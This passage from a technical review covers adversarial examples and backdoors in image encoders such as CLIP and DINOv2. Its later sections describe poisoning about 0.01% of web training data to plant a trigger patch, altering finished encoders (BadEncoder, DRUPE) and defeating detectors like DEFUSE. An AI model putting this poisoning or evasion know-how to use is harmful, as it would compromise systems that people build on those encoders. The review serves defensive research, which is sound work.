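| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Flipping the image restores a third of the accuracy under PGD, which shows how closely PGD fits its changes to the exact pixels. Dithering with blur gives the best balance, but most of the protection comes from the blur, which alone keeps about 70% accuracy under SIA. Dithering adds another 10 points.

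The attacks in the table ignore the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the calculation, but rounding has no useful gradient because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Belousov and colleagues therefore also tested an attack that computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing, and they report that the defence held up. As they describe it, the attack includes the rounding but not the blur. A better attack could only lower the accuracy, so results like this are upper limits on accuracy under attack.

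Another defence, *Robustness Tokens* (2025), gives DINOv2 a few extra learned inputs alongside the image. It greatly improved accuracy under attack, but only against attackers who knew the public model and not the extra inputs. If the extra inputs leaked, an attacker could include them when computing the gradient.

### Whether training without labels helps

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one. The attacked scores are averages over several attacks, including some that apply one fixed change to every image, so they are much higher than those for PGD alone:

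| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% |

Three of the seven self-supervised models ended up below the supervised network on ImageNet, so Çağatan and colleagues go too far in concluding that self-supervised models are consistently more robust there. The self-supervised advantage also mostly disappeared in segmentation and object detection, where every encoder lost at least about three quarters of its score.

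Gupta and colleagues had earlier blamed contrastive losses in particular, partly because these push apart images of the same class. But MoCo-v3 came first and SimCLR last, even though both use the same kind of contrastive loss, so other parts of the design seem to matter more. Çağatan and colleagues credit the extra networks that MoCo's later versions added after the encoder, although those versions also differed in other ways.

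### Interference between features

Gradients explain how an attacker finds a harmful change, but not why one exists. One explanation is superposition, because features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the reading of feature j is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is small for an ordinary image, but an attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly.

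Suppose the feature "truck" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change the strength of each feature by at most 0.05. Raising "truck" by 0.05 shifts its reading by 0.05. Raising the other 100 features by 0.05 each shifts it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times as much. To a person, the change would look like a faint mixture of unrelated things rather than the outline of a truck.

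The size of this effect depends on the kind of limit placed on the attacker. The 100 small changes have a combined length of √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the limit is 0.5 on combined length, the attacker could instead change only "truck", which would also shift the reading by 0.5. The best mixture of the two within that limit would shift it by 0.71. Interference therefore makes the attack 1.4 times as strong under a limit on combined length, but 11 times as strong under a limit on each separate change. Image attacks often limit the change to each pixel.

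### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation on a network small enough for them to calculate the best attack. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input x to m numbers, h = W x, with m smaller than k, and gives each class c the score w_c · h. To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker wants to raise the dog score relative to the cat score. A change δ raises the difference by

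(w_dog − w_cat) · W δ.

For a fixed length of δ, the dog score rises most relative to the cat score when δ is parallel to Wᵀ(w_dog − w_cat). In the trained networks, the evidence for each class entered h along roughly the direction that the network used to score that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to w_i · (w_dog − w_cat).

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. Let the directions be (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog" in both networks, and let only the direction for "truck" differ:

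| Direction for "truck" | Change in cat evidence | Change in dog evidence | Change in truck evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

In the second network, the most effective change for getting a cat classified as a dog mainly removes evidence for trucks. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine which attack works best.

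The researchers then ran PGD on trained networks and compared its changes with those the formula predicts. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. The close match is not very surprising, because the network is linear and PGD follows the gradient, which for any two classes is exactly the predicted direction. A more independent test used an attack that relies only on the network's scores. In the largest network, the similarity between its changes and the prediction was 0.55, well above chance but much lower than for PGD.

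Removing the superposition gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack was 92% for 5 classes and 34% for 20 classes.

### Why attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. An attack should therefore transfer between two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation.

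Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions. When evidence for the different classes occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and evidence for neighbouring classes often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

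This suggests that if capable networks converge on the same representation, as Huh and colleagues argue, attacks would transfer more easily between them. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks transfer irregularly, which would fit a partial convergence, but they didn't compare how their encoders arrange features.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classification. They measured how strongly each attack pushed the image towards every class, and correlated this with the pushes expected from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since these would match anyway. In one example, a change that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

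On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of dimensions effectively used fell from 29 to 6.

One of the control experiments makes it doubtful that this interference is the main cause of the vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the low accuracy at every width as evidence that a lack of capacity isn't the cause. By the same reasoning, overlap in the last layer can't be the main reason the attacks succeed. This overlap predicts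 which other classes an attack will disturb, but not whether the attack will work. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but the experiment didn't measure it.

The shared arrangement may also be limited to weaker networks. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of labelled images, accuracy was close to 100%, the class directions were about equally far apart, and their order differed between runs. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

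### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider it possible that superposition is the primary cause. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuilds all 100:

h = W x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The first experiment varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. When features are rarely active together, interference seldom does any harm, so the network represents more features. The more features a network packed into each dimension, the more damage an attack of a given relative size did. The exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the amount of superposition isn't the only thing that matters.

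This experiment also changed the data on which the researchers tested the attacks. In the second experiment, they kept the data the same and changed robustness by including attacked inputs in training. The networks then represented fewer features per dimension. In Gorton and Lewis's example, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Superposition and robustness therefore affect each other in the toy network.

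The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is indirect. Nobody has a list of its features, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them or control how many the network represents. Instead, they fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of the network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the representations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and write that they know of no other explanation. But robust training might also make a network discard fine detail, which would make its representation simpler and easier to rebuild however its features are arranged.

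They also report that PGD increased the number of active entries in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18 from 126 to 351. The interference account predicts an increase, but the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images and might need more entries for any unfamiliar representation. Small input changes can also affect an autoencoder's entries much more than they affect the network, as Li and colleagues found for language models.

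### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued instead that the cause lies in the data. They proposed that images contain patterns, perhaps faint textures, that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network misread them, for instance a dog as a cat, and labelled each image with the wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images could then classify ordinary ones. The changes that made a dog register as a cat must therefore have contained some real information about cats.

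This seems to conflict with the interference account, in which the change consists mostly of features unrelated to cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that those features are useful but in the wrong combination, so a new network could still learn something from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Çağatan and colleagues report that later research found the fragile patterns less useful for contrastive learning, predicting hidden parts of images, and diffusion models. If a pattern helps one kind of training much more than another, the data alone can't explain why networks rely on it.

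Attacks can succeed even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Stevinson and colleagues trained a toy network on a task where the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the data had no misleading texture, but attacks still worked. Networks trained on the same independent data also shared only 5% of their attacks. If the data alone explained the attacks, most of them would transfer.

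### High dimensions

Other researchers, including Gilmer and colleagues (2018), attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose the inputs form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 150,528 dimensions. A typical input is then about 388 from the centre. If the network misclassifies 1% of the inputs, and a flat boundary separates them from the rest, that boundary is only about 2.3 from the centre. A typical input is also about 2.3 from the boundary, a tiny distance compared with 388.

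This argument shows that rare errors can be close to almost every input. It doesn't predict which change will cause an error, or why one network resists attacks better than another on the same images. The numbers also don't apply to photographs, because photographs don't form a round cloud.

### Clusters merged into one direction

A third possible explanation is training itself. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei and colleagues prove that training a simple two-layer network on clustered data favours solutions that classify new inputs well but are easy to attack. *Feature Averaging* (2024) explains how this can happen when a class consists of several clusters.

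Suppose a dataset has 50 clusters of cats and 50 clusters of trucks in 1,000 dimensions. Each cluster's centre is 10 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. A network that represents every cluster separately can place the boundary halfway between a cat cluster and the nearest truck cluster. Their centres are 14.1 units apart, so the boundary is about 7 units from each.

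The network could instead add the cat centres, subtract the truck centres and use only the direction of the resulting vector. Because the centres are perpendicular, this vector has length 10 × √100 = 100. A cat centre's dot product with it is 10² = 100, so the centre's distance to the boundary is 100/100 = 1.

This second solution works well on ordinary inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every dimension moves a typical input by 9.5 in total, but by only about 0.3 along the direction that determines its category. The network is still right more than 99.9% of the time, although a deliberate change of slightly more than 1 is enough to change its answer. *Feature Averaging* proves that in its setting, gradient descent finds a solution of this kind, although a much more robust one exists. With k clusters, the change needed to alter the network's answer is smaller than in the robust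 solution by a factor of about √k.

The arithmetic resembles that of interference. The combined direction has an overlap of magnitude 0.1 with each of the 100 cluster directions, so an attacker can add or remove a little of every cluster. But the cluster directions are perpendicular, so the network has no superposition and is still vulnerable.

These explanations can all be true of the same network. High dimensions let many small effects add up, the data determine which patterns are worth learning, and overlapping or merged directions determine which combinations of patterns change the answer. But the explanations conflict over what an attack contains. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attack that turns a dog into a cat adds real, though fragile, evidence of a cat, whereas if interference is the main cause, most of the change is unrelated to cats. The explanations also suggest different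 remedies, such as removing fragile patterns from the data, reducing overlap or keeping clusters separate.

A small experiment supports the last of these. Xie, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, trained each layer of a network to keep handwritten digits of the same class close together and different classes a chosen distance apart. For some distances, the network resisted attacks much better than an ordinary one, without training on attacked images. Dense associative memory gave a similar result on the same digits. However, Xie and colleagues used class labels and tested an attack that takes only one gradient step, which makes it weaker than PGD.

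### What applies to encoders trained without labels

The interference formula doesn't depend on labels. If a linear probe on a linear encoder uses the vectors w_cat and w_truck, the best attack on the probe is again parallel to Wᵀ(w_truck − w_cat). Label-free encoders probably also use superposition, since telling millions of photographs apart takes many features. But they have no classification layer that gives the directions of those features, so researchers can't check the prediction as directly.

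For a linear encoder with weight matrix W, the input change of a given size that moves the representation furthest is the one that W stretches most. Such a change exists even if all the features are perpendicular, so the attacks on distances between representations are not evidence of interference.

The proofs about merged clusters don't directly apply to encoders trained without labels, because they assume training with labels. A contrastive loss doesn't train the encoder to combine different kinds of cat. The probe might still combine them, since it has only one direction for "cat", however many clusters the cats form. If it does, classifying an image by its nearest neighbours could be more robust than using a probe, but none of these studies tested this.

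The most direct evidence from an encoder trained without class labels comes from a preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on CLIP, which learned from captions. They altered images to make the network misclassify them, then passed one layer's representations through a sparse autoencoder before the next layer. The network still misclassified 98% to 99% of the altered images when the autoencoder was applied at three of the four layers tested, and 89% at the last. The autoencoder's dictionary therefore captures most of what makes the attack work, but the result doesn't show whether the features interfere with one another.

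### Misleading written words

Handwritten text in an image can also make CLIP misclassify it. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod, though a person would still recognise an apple. An attacker needs only a pen and paper, with no gradient or copy of the network. This isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the change is large and easy to see.

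This is probably because words visible in a photograph often appear in its caption too. Reading them helps CLIP match the two, so the written word and the object end up with similar representations. CLIP also turns small differences in similarity into confident answers. Its temperature is about 0.01, so if "iPod" has a cosine similarity only 0.05 higher than "apple", the odds in its favour are e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

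This is a shortcut, like backgrounds and camera traces, but an attacker can add it at will. Prince and colleagues found that an encoder trained only on images may also have units that respond to writing, but it has no captions from which to learn that the word "iPod" refers to the device.

### Adversarial training

The most common way to make the network itself more robust is adversarial training. At each step, the researcher attacks the current network and then trains it to give the right answer for the attacked inputs. When there are no labels, the attack is the change that most increases the contrastive loss, which makes two versions of the same photograph as hard to match as possible. Training then brings their representations back together. Çağatan and colleagues note that encoders trained this way are still less robust than ones trained with labels.

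Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Gen-AF, an earlier method that adapts an existing encoder, raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 82.0% to 68.7%. If all errors are equally bad, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when at least a third of the images have been attacked. If misclassifying an attacked image does far more harm than misclassifying an ordinary one, it can be worthwhile at a much lower share.

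Gorton and Lewis suggest that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a network that has to reduce superposition can represent fewer features. The account based on fragile patterns also predicts a loss, because those patterns help to classify ordinary images.

Lei and colleagues claim to avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Their system combines two adversarially trained encoders with a third that learns only from ordinary images of the user's own task, and relies on whichever part is more confident. In one set of tests with encoders originally trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 66% to 95% on house numbers. The large gain probably comes from the third encoder, which trained on house numbers directly, so it doesn't show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy. They also assume that attackers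 work from the public encoders. An attacker with a copy of the whole system could try to make the wrong part more confident.

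## Poisoned data and tampered encoders

An adversarial example changes only one input, but an attacker can also change the encoder itself, by corrupting its training data or altering its weights afterwards. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the encoder misplace any image carrying a chosen mark, such as a small patterned square. The encoder behaves normally on images without the mark, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

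### Why training without labels is exposed

Much of the data for self-supervised training comes from the web, in quantities too large for anyone to inspect. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that nobody reviews the images and captions used for models like CLIP. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors, but it was not designed as a security measure. Public image collections are often lists of links, and the image at a link can change later. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite an estimate that an attacker could corrupt 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for about $10.

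The training objective adds to the problem because a contrastive loss can reward an encoder for relying on a patterned square, just as it rewarded reliance on the random bits in the feature suppression experiments. Attackers exploit this to plant a backdoor.

### Poisoning a small share of the data

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-type models on 3 million captioned images from the web. They added a small patch to 300 of the images (0.01%) and gave them captions about a target class. Adding the patch to a new image then made the model assign it to that class 50% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images was not significantly lower. Earlier attacks on supervised training that kept the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of the data. Three poisoned examples were enough to cause an error on one particular photograph in 40% of attempts.

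With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share, up to a point, but these results don't show how many an attack would need among hundreds of millions of images.

An attacker can name the target in the captions used to train CLIP. When an encoder learns from images alone, the attacker has to rely on which pictures carry the mark. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) reproduced two such attacks using 650 marked images, roughly 0.5% of a collection of 100 ImageNet classes. The encoders placed 51% of marked test images in the target class when the mark was simple and 87% when an algorithm had optimised it.

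### How a mark becomes a category

The poisoned photographs in the CLIP experiment had only the patch and the subject of their captions in common, so the model could match them with their captions by learning a direction for the patch. As a result, two images with the patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for two ordinary images.

A simple calculation shows how strong that direction must be. Suppose a photograph's own representation has length 1, and the mark adds a perpendicular vector of length s. The similarity between two marked photographs is then

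(0.1 + s²) / (1 + s²),

which equals 0.78 when s is about 1.76. The mark therefore counts for more than everything else in the picture. If the added vector points towards the trucks, a marked cat has a cosine of 0.87 with the truck direction and only 0.49 with its original direction, so a classifier will usually call it a truck.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, add that without labels, an attack can't rely only on the mark placed on poisoned images. If the mark has too little influence, the marked images don't group together, and if it has too much, they form a separate group only weakly connected to the target class. In a successful attack, the encoder learns the mark and the images' ordinary content together, and the loss on poisoned examples falls about as fast as on clean ones.

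This defeats defences that look for examples a network learns suspiciously fast. Huang, Erfani and colleagues tried one such defence on a poisoned CLIP model. It rated a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest it failed for a different reason, which is that an example's contrastive loss also depends on which other images are in its batch.

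### Altering a finished encoder

An attacker who controls a trained encoder can modify it directly, without corrupting its original data. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) describe *BadEncoder* as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. They modified trained encoders so that marked images received representations close to those of a target, while the encoders remained accurate on other images. Classifiers later built on these encoders inherited the backdoor. The attack worked on an encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP.

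In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with a classifier for house numbers, which assigned 99.5% of marked images to the target class and still classified 79% of clean images correctly. They also connected a tampered CLIP encoder to an unaltered language model, and the system's captions mentioned the attacker's chosen concept for 99% of marked photographs. A newer attack, DRUPE, also spreads out the representations of marked images like those of clean ones, so that they are harder to detect.

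### Removing poisoned examples and retraining

A defender who has the training data can train a model on all of it, delete the examples whose representations look suspicious, and train again. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that poisoned examples form a tight cluster far from the clean data, and they searched for it in random batches of 1,024 images. If 0.01% of the data are poisoned, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. Its nearest neighbours are then distant clean images, so it looks like an outlier rather than part of a cluster.

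One of their scores for an image q is the average, over its k nearest neighbours o, of

d(q) / d(o),

where d is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.9 for a poisoned image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. An image in surroundings of even density scores about 1.

Across ten attacks on models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, poisoned examples got higher suspicion scores than clean ones 97% to almost 100% of the time. For vision transformers, the range was 71% to 99%. Even at 99.86%, about 3,200 clean images in a collection of 2.3 million would outrank a typical poisoned one, and only about 230 images are poisoned. But deleting clean images does little harm. When the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% and retrained from scratch, the success rate of most attacks fell below 1%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

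The method works less well on encoders trained without captions. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' tests, it caught 92% of marked images for the caption-based attack but about half, no better than chance, for the two attacks on image-only training. This result fits Li, Pang and colleagues' account, in which poisoned images mix with the target class.

People who download a trained encoder rarely have its training data. They can continue training the encoder on clean examples, as the CleanCLIP method does, but Huang, Li and colleagues report that a later attack exposed the limits of this repair.

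### Checking inputs to a suspect encoder

The alternative is to keep the encoder and check each image it receives. BackdoorIDS does this using only the image and the encoder. It covers the image patch by patch and computes a new representation at each step. An ordinary image's representation changes gradually, but a marked image's barely changes until the patches hide enough of the mark to stop it from working, and then it jumps. BackdoorIDS flags the image if its representations form more than one cluster.

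In tests of five attacks, BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of marked images but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. In the DRUPE test, where about 5% of images were marked, only 523 of the 2,661 flagged images were marked. Rejecting every flagged image reduced the BadEncoder attack's success rate from 99.5% to 4.5%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 79% to 66%.

DEFUSE turns the suspect encoder's representation of an image back into a picture, using a diffusion model fine-tuned for that purpose. If the encoder gives a marked photograph of a cat the representation of a banana, the diffusion model generates a banana. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, then compares the generated picture with the original, and DEFUSE flags the original if the similarity is low. Comparing pixels works much less well, because a representation retains the subject of a photograph but loses most of its layout.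 On the caption-based attack, DEFUSE scored a marked image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.7% of the time with DINOv2 and 74% of the time with pixel distances.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE caught between 75.5% and 98% of marked images, and 77% to 92% of its alarms were correct. About half of the test images seem to have carried a mark, which makes alarms more likely to be correct than if marks were rare. The results for the simple image-only attack imply that DEFUSE flagged about 20% of clean images. At that rate, only 4% of its alarms would be correct if 1% of images were marked. Chen, Gui and colleagues also ran a test in which 1% of the data was infected and each defence could remove at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE filtered the caption-based attack effectively but failed on the others.

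*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder with trusted ones. It builds on Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that capable networks converge on similar representations, and treats a mismatch between the encoders' representations of an image as a sign of tampering. Ordinary encoders also often differ in which images they place close together, so the defence first uses clean images to learn how their representations normally correspond. It can then flag a representation that doesn't fit, or replace it with one that does.

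With two trusted encoders, replacement cut the average success of seven attacks from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on marked images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the trusted encoders, which supply information about every image. A user who has them could often use one directly, so the defence is most useful when an existing system depends on the suspect encoder.

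Results for the same detector also vary between papers. The detector DeDe caught 89% of images marked by BadEncoder in a test by Huang, Li and colleagues, but 69% in one by Chen, Gui and colleagues, who attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger images. Each team tested its own method against its rivals', so independent comparisons would be more informative.

### Attackers who know the defence

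Chen, Gui and colleagues tested DEFUSE against an attacker who knows the whole system and adds a faint adversarial change to make the generated picture resemble the original. The probability that a marked image looks more suspicious than a clean one fell to 0.78. Without this change, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.997 in tests of three attacks. Adding random noise to the altered images raised the probability to 0.90, but that figure may be too optimistic because an attacker who expected the noise could account for it when computing the change.

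The Platonic Defense fails if an attacker can also corrupt the trusted encoders. Chen, Dong and colleagues used four of them and varied which ones were corrupted:

| Corrupted encoders | Attack success if SigLIP 2 is clean | Attack success if SigLIP 2 is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| One | 0% | 26% |
| Two | 0% to 0.5% | 46% to 78% |
| Three | 4% | 68% to 96% |
| All four | – | 100% |

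The defence relies far more on SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text, than on the other three encoders. Adding trusted encoders therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the defence relies mostly on one of them.

The choice of target may matter too. Many of these tests used a target such as "banana", which has little to do with most marked images. A mark that made cats look like lynxes would cause less disagreement between encoders, and DEFUSE would generate a picture much closer to the original.

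### Laboratory backdoors and real ones

In all these attack experiments, the researchers planted the marks themselves. The closest case from real data appears to be an accident. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in Conceptual Captions, the public collection that Carlini and Terzis had used. These pictures make up about 0.03% of the collection, three times the share in the poisoning experiment.

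To test whether models had learned a backdoor from these pictures, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make other images register as the cake. They found one for their own model that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images, and one for a publicly released OpenCLIP model that worked on 99%. Both models therefore have the weakness, but it is less certain that the repeated pictures caused it, because such a search can also find patterns that fool a network trained on clean data. Retraining without the cake pictures and repeating the search would show whether they did.

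Nobody knows how many public encoders contain deliberate backdoors. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that there are none, since a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged and the attacker may never use it. Scanning public encoders with current detectors wouldn't give a reliable count, because the detectors raise many false alarms and their developers tuned and tested them on known attacks.

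Defenders also can't be sure which encoders to trust. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 were themselves trained largely on web images. If the same poisoned pages entered the training data of several encoders, those encoders might agree about a marked image, and a defence based on disagreement between encoders would miss it.
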